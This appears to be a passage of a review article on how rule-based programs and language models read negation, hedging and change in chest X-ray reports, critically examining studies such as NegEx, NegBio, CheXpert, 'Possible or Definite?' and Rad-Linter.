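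That project asked its models only whether anything had changed between two reports, and let them answer that they were unsure. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched a trained annotator on 96.0% of 200 pairs, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B matched on 89.5%. Because there was only one annotator, we can't know how often a second would have agreed with the model on the mismatches.

### Programs that write the report

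Wang and colleagues built L-MIMIC to grade programs that look at a patient's X-rays and draft the report. They tested seven of these programs on 1,755 cases and used F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, to score how often the draft described the same change as the radiologist's report.

| Program | Uses earlier exams | No change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | no | 54.5 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
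| MedVersa | no | 52.2 | 12.0 | 17.3 |
| L_R2Gen | yes | 59.3 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| MLRG | yes | 57.7 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| HC-LLM | yes | 62.2 | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| Maira2 | yes | 67.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Libra | yes | 66.5 | 22.4 | 24.3 |

No program reached 25 on worsening or improvement. R2Gen and MedVersa receive no earlier image or report, so they have no basis for writing "unchanged". They still score above 50 on no change, because most findings are stable and "unchanged" is usually correct.

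These scores depend on several skills, since a program has to see the change, mention it and get the direction right before the labelling model reads the result. Labelling errors explain little of the shortfall. When the team relabelled the radiologists' reports for 400 cases with Gemini 3 Flash, Maira2's score on worsening rose from 26.2 to 28.0. When clinical experts labelled 100 cases by hand, Maira2 scored 26.7 on worsening and 32.7 on improvement, a little better than on the full test but still poor. However, the experts' ranking of the seven programs agreed least with Qwen2.5-32B's on worsening. MedVersa scored 9.3 there by the experts' labels and 22.2 by the model's, although 100 reports contain too few cases of worsening to draw much from one program's score.

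Maeng and colleagues found much the same with a different scorer and a partly different set of programs. Ten existing programs left out 71% to 87% of the changes radiologists had reported, and nine of the ten got none of the 87 resolved findings right. The team's own system uses a separate component to decide how each finding has changed before it writes any text. The system left out 46% of the changes and doubled the best earlier score for matching the direction of change, from 0.193 to 0.394 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was still much better at stable findings (an F1 of 0.511) than at increased ones (0.316) or resolved ones (0.193).

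When the team removed that component, the score for change fell to 0.148, but the usual measures of overall report quality hardly moved. One of them, which compares the medical facts in two reports, fell only from 0.270 to 0.260. Change words are a small part of the text, so a program can get most of them wrong and still get a good overall score.

Scores for change also don't account for how sure the radiologist was. In an example that Maeng and colleagues present as a success, the radiologist wrote that the oedema was "perhaps minimally worse", and the system's draft describes it as "worsened compared with the prior exam". Both phrases get the label "increased", so the draft gets a full score.

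## Is negation settled?

Radiologists list what they did not find so that the doctor knows they looked for it. In *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) ran a program over 42,160 hospital reports of ten kinds, and it marked pneumothorax as absent in 98% of mentions. As with "no change", a program could score well on pneumothorax by always marking it absent.

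Programs have read most negation correctly for 25 years. The remaining problem is phrases such as "no large effusion" and "no definite consolidation", which rule out less than they seem to.

### NegEx on one sentence

*A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (2001) describes the team's program, NegEx, which is a short set of hand-written patterns. It takes a sentence in which another program has already marked the findings, and decides for each finding whether the sentence denies it. An invented example of such a sentence is "No focal consolidation, large pleural effusion, pulmonary oedema or pneumothorax."

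1. NegEx drops the punctuation and treats each marked finding as a single word.
2. It looks for a cue such as "no", "without" or "no evidence of". It ignores cues inside phrases that only look like negation, such as "not ruled out" or "gram-negative".
3. It applies the cue to every finding that follows with at most five words in between. A few cues, such as "unlikely", apply to a finding that comes before them.

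| Finding | Words between "no" and the finding | NegEx's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 1 | absent |
| Pleural effusion | 3 | absent |
| Pulmonary oedema | 4 | absent |
| Pneumothorax | 6 | not absent |

The radiologist has ruled out a pneumothorax, but the term comes one word too late in the list for NegEx to mark it as negated. NegEx's answer for the effusion is also doubtful, because the sentence rules out only a large one and NegEx ignores the word "large".

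A wider window would fix the list but cause other errors. The paper explains scope with the sentence "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", where "no" applies only to the infiltrates. Only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia", so if the tachycardia is among the marked findings, NegEx will label it as negated too.

The team tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries. Its precision was 84.5% and its recall 77.8%, for an F1 of 0.81. It missed some negated findings in long lists and others followed by a cue that was not in its patterns, as in "nephrotic syndrome was ruled out". It also made errors with "not", which was a correct cue only 58% of the time. The sentence "This is not the source of the infection", for example, implies that the patient has an infection.

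The team had listed "versus" as a negation cue for NegEx, but the word is a hedge. "Pneumonia versus bronchitis" means that the doctor has not decided between them. NegEx was wrong all 16 times it used the cue, and its precision would have been 89% without "versus".

Doctors had little trouble with the same sentences. Pairs of them read 200 and disagreed about one finding. Radiology reports also tend to repeat the same few negation phrases. In the larger study, "no" and "no evidence" made up about 90% of the negations that NegEx found in 6,645 chest X-ray reports. Doctors also checked 813 findings that NegEx had marked absent in all kinds of report, and agreed with 97% of them. The study did not count the negations that NegEx missed.

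### Following the grammar instead of counting words

Later programs dropped the fixed window. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended NegEx with terms that end a cue's reach. *NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used a parser to work out the grammar of each sentence, so it could follow the links between words however long the list. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", it can connect "clear" to the effusion, which a five-word window can't. On 977 radiology reports, NegBio had an F1 of 0.96 for negated findings, compared with 0.82 for NegEx. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms.

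Most of NegBio's remaining errors were of other kinds. Its parser had trouble with phrases that lack a verb, such as "No definite pleural effusion seen", which are common in radiology reports. NegBio also had no rule for "cannot exclude", in which two negative words express uncertainty.

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) solved that second problem in *CheXpert* by changing the order of the rules. Their labeller had a rule that "exclude" makes a finding negative, so it labelled "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as no pneumothorax. They added a stage before the negation rules that catches "cannot exclude" and marks the finding uncertain. On 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled, the finished labeller scored 0.952 on negation and 0.848 on uncertainty.

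### Phrases that GPT-4 misread

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 can misjudge which findings in a list a "no" covers. From the sentence "there is no pneumothorax, large effusion, or congestion", it concluded in one run out of five that the patient had a pleural effusion. It seems to have applied "no" only to the pneumothorax and read "large effusion" as a new statement. NegEx would have marked all three findings absent, because at most four words separate each from "no". Long lists should still cause a language model fewer errors than NegEx, because it does not count words.

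Majority voting removed this error, but a hospital that runs each report only once cannot use it. Language models also make such errors outside medicine. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) notes that they have long struggled with negation, and traces how they process a prompt that contains it. Attention heads, the components that pick out relevant words, attend less to the answer they would otherwise support. If that shift is sometimes too small, a model will answer as if the "no" were missing.

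Partial negation is harder to score because the usual labels do not fit it. "No large effusion" rules out a large effusion but not a small one. Radiologists have good reason to write this because a little fluid can be invisible on a frontal X-ray. Neither the answer key's "absent" nor GPT-4's "present" quite fits the earlier sentence about trace effusions. "Absent" is adequate for a doctor deciding whether there is enough fluid to drain, but it is a bad label for training a classifier to spot small effusions.

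By contrast, GPT-4 was plainly wrong to read "nearly resolved" as meaning that the finding was absent. It also failed to recognise an effusion in fluid that "did not accumulate acutely". It made both errors in all five runs, so voting did not help.

Lists of cue words will not reliably prevent models from misreading "nearly resolved". The labelling prompt in *Interpreting Chest X-rays Like a Radiologist* (2025) counts a finding as absent if the report calls it "cleared" or "resolved". *Instruction-Guided Lesion Segmentation for Chest X-rays with Automatically Generated Large-Scale Dataset* (2025) counts "resolved" as absent and "improved" as present. Neither has a rule for "nearly". A model that matches "resolved" will mark a nearly resolved effusion as absent. The original NegEx would correctly mark it as present, but only because "resolved" is not among its cues, so it would also mark fully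 resolved effusions as present.

### Two studies of trained and prompted models

Su, Babore and Kahn (2024), in *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, compared the rule-based program medspaCy with CAN-BERT. CAN-BERT is a small BERT-type classifier trained on hospital notes, not a general-purpose model as the title might suggest. They drew 2,800 terms at random from 984 reports of all kinds, about a third of them X-rays. Two medical students labelled each term as negated or not.

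medspaCy and CAN-BERT each found about 79% of the negated terms. But medspaCy wrongly marked 569 other terms as negated, while CAN-BERT did so for only 94, so their F1 scores were 0.492 and 0.777.

Both scores are below the 0.84 to 0.89 that the same paper gives for older rule-based systems on clinical text such as discharge summaries. NegEx is one of those systems, although its own published figures work out at 0.81. Only 14% of the terms in the 2024 sample were negated, which lowers precision just as it does for rare changes, so the lower scores don't show that negation detection has got worse. CAN-BERT wrongly marked 4% of the non-negated terms as negated, and medspaCy 24%. If half of the terms had been negated and the error rates had stayed the same, CAN-BERT's F1 would have been 0.86 and medspaCy's 0.78.

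The definition of negation probably lowered the scores as well. The annotators counted a term as negated only if the report explicitly stated that it was absent, so "No clear pneumothorax" and "Rule out gallstones" were both "not negated". A rule that treats a term after "no" as negated would be marked wrong on the first. The paper does not report how many of the false alarms arose this way.

Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label-Efficient Negation Detection*, tested much newer models on 6,000 English-language reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. They instructed GPT-5.3 Chat, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus to delete negated text from a report and leave the rest unchanged, with ten worked examples in the prompt. They then checked whether the models had correctly deleted or kept 12 alert words, such as "pneumothorax"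 and "fracture", in 1,200 test reports.

They also trained small BERT-type models to do the same job. Some learned from 4,200 reports that a radiologist had labelled. Others learned from labels that the large models had produced. This method, called knowledge distillation, saves most of the labelling work.

| Program | F1 on the alert words |
|---|---|
| Small models, human labels | 0.977 to 0.985 |
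| GPT-5.3 Chat, ten examples | 0.974 |
| Gemma 4, ten examples | 0.957 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, ten examples | 0.950 |
| Small models, labels from a large model | 0.924 to 0.972 |

GPT-5.3 Chat scored within about 0.01 of the small models trained on thousands of human labels. It recognised 98.8% of the 982 alert words negated in ordinary sentences, missing about 12. The small models are far cheaper to run, though. One processed the 1,200 reports in 57 seconds for about a cent, while GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost about 22 dollars.

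Distillation was weakest on shorthand such as "(–) Metastasis". BERT found 97% of these negations after training on human labels but only 66% after training on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat, which itself found 97%. Part of the loss from distillation came from GPT-5.3 Chat's own errors. Of 29 alert words that one small model got right with human labels but wrong with distilled ones, GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same error on 13.

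These scores are well above the 0.84 to 0.89 of the older rules, but the test is easier than the 2024 one. About half of the alert words were negated, so false alarms lowered the scores less. The person who wrote the original labels also refined the prompt, and all the reports come from one institution. The 12 alert words do not include effusion or oedema, so the test doesn't measure whether GPT-5.3 Chat would still misread "no large effusion" or an effusion that has "nearly resolved".

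### Where annotators draw the line at "absent"

Some of the remaining disagreement is over what "absent" should cover. RadGraph, a dataset that labels the findings in a report as present, absent or uncertain, treats the consolidation in "No definite focal consolidation identified" as uncertain. GPT-4 labelled it absent, and Liu and colleagues counted this among the errors that are often ambiguous. Yet a worked example in their own RadGraph prompt labels the pneumothorax in "No convincing evidence of pneumothorax" as absent. It is hard to see why the two findings should be labelled differently.

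Other annotators use different categories. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating reports, separates "confidently absent" from "likely absent" and has a neutral level for findings that the radiologist could not assess.

| Wording | Counted as absent | Counted as something else |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", "less likely" | NegEx; *Interpreting Chest X-rays Like a Radiologist* | *CLEAR* has a level for "likely absent" |
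| "No convincing", "no definite", "no clear" | RadGraph, for "no convincing evidence" | RadGraph, for "no definite"; Su and colleagues, for "no clear" |
| "Unremarkable" or "clear", with no finding named | Irvin and colleagues, for "unremarkable" | Not recorded in *Instruction-Guided Lesion Segmentation for Chest X-rays* |
| The image was too poor to tell | Weng and colleagues | Neutral in *CLEAR* |

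The first two rows are hedges. Radiologists in the survey by Lakhani and colleagues put "unlikely" at nearly a 25% chance, so a labeller that marks it "absent" discards that doubt. The third row depends on how much a labeller should infer. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) treats "pleural spaces are clear" as meaning no effusion or pneumothorax, as most doctors would.

The fourth row depends on what the labels are for. Weng and colleagues wanted to highlight findings that need urgent attention, so a finding that nobody could assess should not set off an alert. The same label would be dangerous in a search for patients who need another scan. Weng and colleagues say their scheme is not meant as a general standard, and this labeling choice barely affected their results, because only nine of the roughly 1,160 negated alert words in the test set were speculative.

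A plain "no" in front of a finding or a list of findings is close to settled. Doctors almost always agree on what it means, and GPT-5.3 Chat misses about one case in a hundred. "No definite" and "unlikely" belong with the hedges, and a model can't settle them by reading better alone, because the correct label depends on the test's annotation rules. Neither study measures how much of the remaining error comes from these conventions. In 33 of 137 errors in GPT-4's RadGraph results, the model identified the finding correctly but gave it the wrong status, mostly because of confusion over "uncertain", and many of those cases were ambiguous.

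## Do models keep a hedge when they rewrite a report?

A model that summarises a report, or rewrites it for a patient, could keep a hedge by copying the radiologist's phrase, but Du, Lu and Qu (2026) found in *Possible or Definite?* that models often fail to do this. They argue that a model can recognise a hedge when asked about it, but drops the hedge when writing a summary.

### Five levels of certainty

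The team took 1,200 documents, 200 of each of six kinds, from hospital notes and pathology reports. Of these, 400 are findings or impression sections of radiology reports, not limited to chest X-rays. A program with hand-written rules searched each document for cues, such as "no evidence of" or "cannot exclude", and paired each cue with its target, the finding it applies to. This gave 9,184 pairs on five levels.

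| Level | Example cues | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | "no", "negative for" | 3,233 | 35% |
| Probable | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 | 23% |
| Possible | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 | 29% |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 | 5% |
| Not asserted | "rule out", "evaluate for" | 706 | 8% |

Three models each did two jobs with every document. One was a short summary for the next doctor to take over the patient's care, and the other was a plain-language version for the patient. Du and colleagues then looked for each target in the output and compared its level of certainty with the original. If the report says "cannot exclude pneumonia", the possible outcomes are these:

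| Rewritten text | How the study counts it |
|---|---|
| No mention of pneumonia | Target not retained |
| "Possible pneumonia" | Uncertainty retained |
| "Probable pneumonia" | Partial shift towards certainty |
| "Pneumonia" | Certainty assertion |
| "Unclear whether there is pneumonia" | Over-hedging |

The study gives the last four as percentages of the targets that the model retained.

Changing "cannot exclude pneumonia" to "pneumonia" alters the meaning a lot, because radiologists generally take "not excluded" to mean that a finding is unlikely. A doctor who reads the original phrase would weigh it against the patient's fever, cough and blood tests, and might order another image. A doctor who takes over at night and reads "pneumonia" is likely to start antibiotics and may stop looking for other causes of the breathlessness, such as heart failure or a clot. A patient who reads the rewritten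 report would believe they had a disease that the radiologist never diagnosed.

### What survived the rewriting

Each model did both jobs twice, once with a basic prompt and once with a longer one that included the sentence "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements".

| Percentages | Targets retained, basic prompt | Same level, basic prompt | Became definite, basic prompt | Same level, longer prompt | Became definite, longer prompt |
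|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55.3 | 43.3 | 41.9 | 62.5 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50.0 | 45.6 | 38.1 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53.4 | 44.4 | 37.9 | 56.2 | 29.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 32.8 | 33.6 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 46.5 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 46.1 | 37.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, for patients | 48.1 | 37.8 | 42.8 | 47.7 | 34.4 |

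With the basic prompt, only 34% to 46% of the retained targets kept their original level of certainty, and 38% to 45% became definite statements. The longer prompt helped, but no more than 63% kept their level.

The percentages make the longer prompt look more effective than it was, because the models also retained more targets with it. In its summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash turned 19 of every 100 targets in the source documents into definite statements with the basic prompt and 15 with the longer one. In Claude Haiku 4.5's versions for patients, the number was about 15 with either prompt, so the longer one would have done almost nothing to protect those patients.

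The models also left out about half of the targets. This need not be an error, since a summary is supposed to be shorter. *The rules of actionable reporting* distinguishes honest doubt from hedging that a radiologist uses to avoid commitment. Omitting an evasive "cannot exclude" probably does little harm, but keeping a finding while dropping the doubt about it is much worse.

### Recognising a hedge and keeping it

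To find out whether the models understand hedges, the team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 pairs, 100 from each level. The prompt gave the model a short passage, the name of the target and a definition of each level. The model had to quote the deciding words and choose the level.

The model chose correctly 78.4% of the time. It was best on plain absence, with an F1 of 94.6, and worst on "possible" (67.0) and "probable" (72.2), which are easy to confuse. When it was given two to five pairs together, its F1 rose to 76.2 on "possible" and 82.7 on "probable", perhaps because it could compare the phrases. It ranked five pairs in exactly the right order only 48% of the time, but this test is strict, since one wrong label can make the whole ranking wrong.

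Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the right level for 78% of pairs when asked directly, but kept it for only 46% of retained targets when summarising. Du and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is whether the model prioritises hedges while shortening a text, not whether it recognises them. The two percentages are hard to compare because negations made up a fifth of the pairs in the direct test but a third of the full set.

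The longer prompt provides better evidence. It raised Gemini's rate for summaries by 17 points on the same documents. One sentence can't teach a model what "may represent" means, so Gemini must already have been able to preserve many of the hedges it dropped. GPT-4 similarly failed to use what it knew when it misread "hyperinflated". But the longer prompt also told the models to keep the original "level of detail as closely as possible", so some of the gain may come from copying more of the text.

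### Doubts about the percentages

The four outcomes for retained targets add up to between 84% and 93%, depending on the model and task, and the paper does not explain why the other 7% to 16% have no category. The gap is largest for Claude Haiku 4.5's patient versions, where the survival rate would be 50% instead of 34% if all of the missing cases had kept their level.

The answer key is also rough. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs and judged 82% of them correct, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.61). The key is sometimes inconsistent. The full list of cues puts "possible" and "could be" under both "possible" and "not asserted", and "concerning for" is an example of "probable" in the main text but appears under "possible" in the full list. "Consistent with" counts as "probable", although radiologists generally use it for near certainty. The study therefore counts shortening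 "consistent with pneumonia" to "pneumonia" as losing a hedge, though few radiologists would object to the change.

A more basic problem is that the key has no level for findings that are definitely present, and allows each target only one entry per document. Notes on a hospital stay often raise a possible diagnosis early and settle it later. If a patient came in to "rule out pneumonia" and a later scan showed pneumonia, the key would contain only the "rule out". The study would then count a summary that correctly said the patient had pneumonia as a distortion.

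The paper also gives no separate results for negations, which make up 35% of the pairs. If models kept nearly every "no", hedges must have survived far less often than the overall figures suggest. But Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the level of only 33.6% of targets in its patient versions, which is less than the share of negations alone, so either it left out many negated findings or the scoring missed negations that were there.

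The scoring may well have missed some hedges and negations. The paper does not describe how the team determined the level of a target in the rewritten text. If they searched for the same list of cues, they would have missed some of the most natural ways to address a patient. The list includes "no", "denies", "absent", "may be" and "may represent", but nothing that matches "you do not have pneumonia" or "you may have pneumonia". Both sentences would count as definite statements that the patient has the disease, which could explain part of the gap between patient versions and summaries.

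Most of these faults make the models look worse than they are, so the true share of hedges that became definite statements is probably below 38% to 45%. The paper does not give enough detail to estimate how far below.

### A second test, on chest X-ray sentences

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, took 800 sentences from MIMIC-CXR findings sections, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording, and asked models to paraphrase them or simplify them for a patient. Instead of using the list of cues, they had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each original with its rewrite, without being told which was which, and decide whether one sounded more certain. They also tested larger models on paraphrasing, which answers one objection to the study by Du and colleagues, that its three models were all much weaker than the strongest available.

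| Model | More certain than the original | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of more sentences than GPT-5.4 mini, and Claude Opus 4.7 changed about as many as Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 mini was the judge, so its own low rate of changes looks suspect, but a small classifier trained on human ratings also ranked it the most faithful of the three GPT models.

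Most models increased a sentence's certainty more often than they reduced it, as Du and colleagues also found. But in that study, models added doubt to only 1% to 2% of targets, while Belem and colleagues found this in up to 16% of sentences. The difference probably comes from the documents, because a model has little to add doubt to in a benchmark with no definite findings.

Models changed certainty much less often when they rewrote whole reports than when they rewrote single sentences. Across 800 complete findings sections, each with at least one uncertain sentence, the certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences. Most sentences in a report are plain descriptions that give a model little to alter. The findings sections that supplied the single sentences average about six sentences each, so this rate means roughly one altered sentence in every three to eight reports. That would still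 affect many reports at a large hospital. Belem and colleagues have not checked the method they used for whole reports against human readers.

The judge can also be wrong. It matched the average opinion of 129 people better than a typical person did, but those people compared sentences about scientific research, not X-rays, and agreed poorly with one another. In one printed example, the radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude". The model rewrote this for the patient as it being difficult to determine whether there is fluid, and the judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain. The two sentences seem about equally doubtful. The judge's count also includes slight changes, which matter much less to a patient than a change from "cannot exclude" to a diagnosis.

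Models overstated certainty more often after repeated rewriting. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". Hospitals also rewrite text in stages, for example from a report to a discharge summary to a patient letter, though seldom five times.

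### Do quality scores notice a lost hedge?

Developers usually judge a rewritten or machine-written report by a similarity score. Losing a hedge barely changes the text, so it should have little effect on the score. Du and colleagues calculated BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in two texts, and it stayed between 82 and 86.5 for all their outputs. When the longer prompt raised the hedge survival rate in Gemini's summaries from 46% to 63%, BERTScore rose by less than two points.

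*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such scores on deliberately introduced errors. The language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote radiology reports with one change each, and clinicians checked the results. One serious hedging error replaced "Whether this is pneumonia is radiographically indeterminate" with "Pneumonia exists". A good score should fall sharply for such a pair. The table compares each score's result on serious hedging errors with its average over all kinds of serious error, on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is better.

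| Score | Serious hedging errors | All serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 60.3 | 87.7 |
| AlignScore | 72.5 | 71.5 |
| GREEN | 83.8 | 74.3 |
| RadGraph | 86.3 | 81.4 |
| RaTEScore | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| BERTScore | 97.7 | 97.3 |

CheXbert penalised hedging errors more than any other kind. This makes sense because a lost hedge changes its label from "uncertain" to "present". Merging "uncertain" into "present" before scoring, as in the 2023 status test with GPT-4, would remove this advantage. GREEN uses a language model to find and explain errors, so it should be better at reading for meaning, but it penalised lost hedges less than most other serious errors. Their average score (83.8) was higher than that for harmless changes to a hedge (77.5). Li and colleagues attribute GREEN's scoring to a list of six error types, none of which concerns hedges.

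The test has only ten serious hedging errors, so one unusual pair could move an average by several points. The clinicians also accept more changes as harmless than Du and colleagues do. For example, they count replacing "A possible infiltrate is suggested" with "An infiltrate is likely present" as harmless, whereas Du and colleagues would count it as a shift towards certainty. A doctor could reasonably treat the patient differently after reading the second version.

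### Hedges in training labels

Losing a hedge may matter less when the output trains an image classifier than when a doctor or patient reads it. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, used GPT-4o to read German reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. The model labelled 25 to 29 findings in each report as true, false or uncertain. The prompt listed typical hedging words in English and German.

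GPT-4o got 98.6% of all the labels right but missed many of the hedges. It found 71 of 125 uncertain cases in test reports from the team's own hospital and 76 of 113 in those from a second hospital, or 62% overall. This weakens the claim that models recognise a hedge when asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when a prompt pointed it to one finding in a short text, but GPT-4o had to notice the hedges itself while filling in a long form. A model writing a summary also has to notice them itself. Models may therefore drop some hedges that they would recognise in a single phrase because they don't notice them in a full page.

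The team then trained two versions of each image classifier, one that counted the uncertain findings as present and one that counted them as absent. The scores did not differ significantly for any finding, which suggests that how researchers treat hedges in training data doesn't matter much.

However, the experiment was unlikely to find a difference. The training and validation data contained only 765 uncertain labels among about 151,000, or 0.5%, and Kreutzer and colleagues say that the result may reflect a lack of statistical power. Also, when GPT-4o missed a hedge, it labelled the finding true or false, and that label was the same in both versions, so the comparison shows only the effect of the hedges that GPT-4o found.

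Chest X-rays are a harder case because radiologists hedge about them far more, especially about pneumonia. Even so, Kreutzer and colleagues note that the developers of CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, also found no significant difference between counting hedged findings as present and counting them as absent, except for atelectasis.

### Reports rewritten for patients

Patients in many countries can now read their own radiology reports, but most reports are too technical for them. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies of reports simplified by language models, mostly OpenAI's GPT models. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of the simplified reports at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.16 for the originals. Clinicians rated the accuracy of the simplified reports at 4.45. Across thirteen of the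 studies, 7.2% of the reports contained an error, and across two, 0.9% contained a clinically significant error.

These rates are hard to reconcile with a study in which two in five hedged or negated findings became definite. Alabed and colleagues' rate counts whole reports rather than findings, which should make it higher, because a report with several hedges has several chances to go wrong. The assessors probably did not notice a missing "may" or did not treat it as an error. They were judging accuracy in general, usually in groups of two to four clinicians per study, and most of the reports were of MRI or CT scans. The clinicians were also less positive about whether the reports were fit to release to patients (3.93) and free of potential harm (3.79).

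*The ethics of simplification* found more errors. In that study, 20% of reports simplified to a seventh-grade reading level, for children of about 12, contained inaccuracies that could change a patient's treatment. Simplified reports stayed accurate only at an eleventh-grade level or above. The simplified X-ray reports in the review by Alabed and colleagues averaged a grade level of 7.3, about the level where the other study found the most inaccuracies. The errors were mainly omissions, wrong conversions of terms and inappropriate generalisations, and a lost hedge could fall under any of these.

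Simple language can still express doubt, as in "You may have pneumonia." Belem and colleagues found that four of their five main models changed the certainty of a sentence less often when simplifying it for a patient than when paraphrasing it. However, only the simplification prompt told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

Patients are less able than doctors to spot a lost hedge. In *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*, radiologists judged a report-simplifying tool accurate 85% of the time, and its developers warn that patients may take its output as a diagnosis. Alabed and colleagues suggest that a clinician approve each simplified report, but say most radiology departments would not have time. They also report that patients want to see the original and simplified versions side by side. Showing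 both would cost a hospital very little, and patients could at least still see the radiologist's "cannot exclude" and ask about it.

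## Does training on radiology reports remove the errors?

If models misread reports because radiologists use words in their own way, a model trained on thousands of reports should misread fewer. If the wording itself is ambiguous, training can't reveal what a radiologist meant by "may represent" and can only teach the model which of two defensible answers a particular test counts as right.

Small models nearly always score higher after training on a task, but the reason is hard to pin down, because training can supply three different things:

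- Radiology knowledge, such as the fact that "hyperinflated" lungs are abnormal. This should help with any hospital's reports and under any labelling rules.
- The conventions of one dataset, such as Chest ImaGenome's rule that a probable finding counts as present. These help on tests with the same rules and can hurt on others.
- The output format, such as a list that a scoring program can read. A model that understands a report perfectly can still score badly without it.

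Any of these could explain a higher score on the dataset that supplied the training labels. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the labelling rules or the hospital and measure how much of the gain remains.

### Rad-Linter's jump from 52.7% to 98.5%

Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) report the largest gain, in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*. Their program, Rad-Linter, looks for disagreements between a report and its X-ray. An image classifier scores the X-ray for each of nine findings, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters compares the scores with the report. A conflict is a score of 0.6 or more for a finding that the report denies, hedges or leaves out, or a score of 0.2 or less for a finding that the report affirms.

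In an earlier version of the test, the team inserted errors into the reports, and a model that received only the text reached an F1 of 90.5. It could spot many of the errors without comparing anything. The team then left the reports unchanged and built groups of four pairs, combining two real reports with two real sets of scores from other patients:

| | High score for atelectasis | Low score for atelectasis |
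|---|---|---|
| Report A: "No atelectasis" | conflict | consistent |
| Report B: "Atelectasis is present" | consistent | conflict |

The scores for the other eight findings agree with both reports. A program that reads only report A receives the same text twice and gives the same answer twice, so exactly one answer is right. The same is true of a program that reads only report B or only the scores. Any such program gets 50% of the pairs right and never gets a whole group right.

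| | Pairs right | Whole groups right | Pairs right, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 52.7% | 0% | 50.8% |
| Keyword rules | 80.5% | 56.5% | 75.3% |
| Rad-Linter, trained on 1,816 pairs | 98.5% | 94.4% | 93.4% |

The untrained model's score is a poor measure of how well it reads. It reported a conflict in 224 of the 262 conflicting pairs, but also in 210 of the 262 consistent ones. The task requires comparing numbers with cut-offs as well as understanding the text, and a model this small may fail at either. A larger untrained model, with 24 billion parameters, did much better when it only had to label the reports. Given written instructions, it agreed with the reference labels on 91.5% to 99.8% of reports, depending on the finding.

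The training setup also mattered a great deal. With an earlier setup, the model scored 51% to 59%, below the keyword rules. The team then cut the answer from five fields to three, tripled the number of passes through the training data and stopped filtering the training reports. Some of the final gain therefore probably came from the model learning how to answer.

Rad-Linter's win over the keyword rules is less impressive than it looks because the answer key also comes from keyword rules, so a checker built on the key's own rules would score 100%. The key counts "heart is enlarged" as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and "volume loss" as atelectasis. The competing rules recognise neither phrase, and cardiomegaly and atelectasis make up 99 of the 131 groups in the main test. Rad-Linter could learn the key's vocabulary from its training labels. Some of that vocabulary is radiology knowledge,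 but some is convention. For example, the key counts "infiltrate" as pneumonia, although an infiltrate is an appearance and pneumonia is a diagnosis.

The test also counts a high score for a hedged report, such as one that says "possible atelectasis", as an error, which Cheng and colleagues call "a test convention, not a clinical rule". Only 17 of the 524 pairs in the main test are of this kind. The keyword rules got 11 of them right, and Rad-Linter got nearly all.

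For the main test, Cheng and colleagues kept only reports on which two labellers, the rules behind the answer key and the 24-billion-parameter model, agreed about all nine findings. The two agreed fully on 74.8% of reports, but on only 53.7% of the 914 reports that affirm or hedge at least one finding, even though the model's instructions contained the same conventions as the rules. The main test therefore leaves out many of the reports that are hardest to label. The second test includes such reports, and Rad-Linter still scored 93.4%, but the rules alone produced that test's answer key. No clinician checked the labels, so it is unclear how many disagreements came from ambiguous wording and how many from a labeller's mistake.

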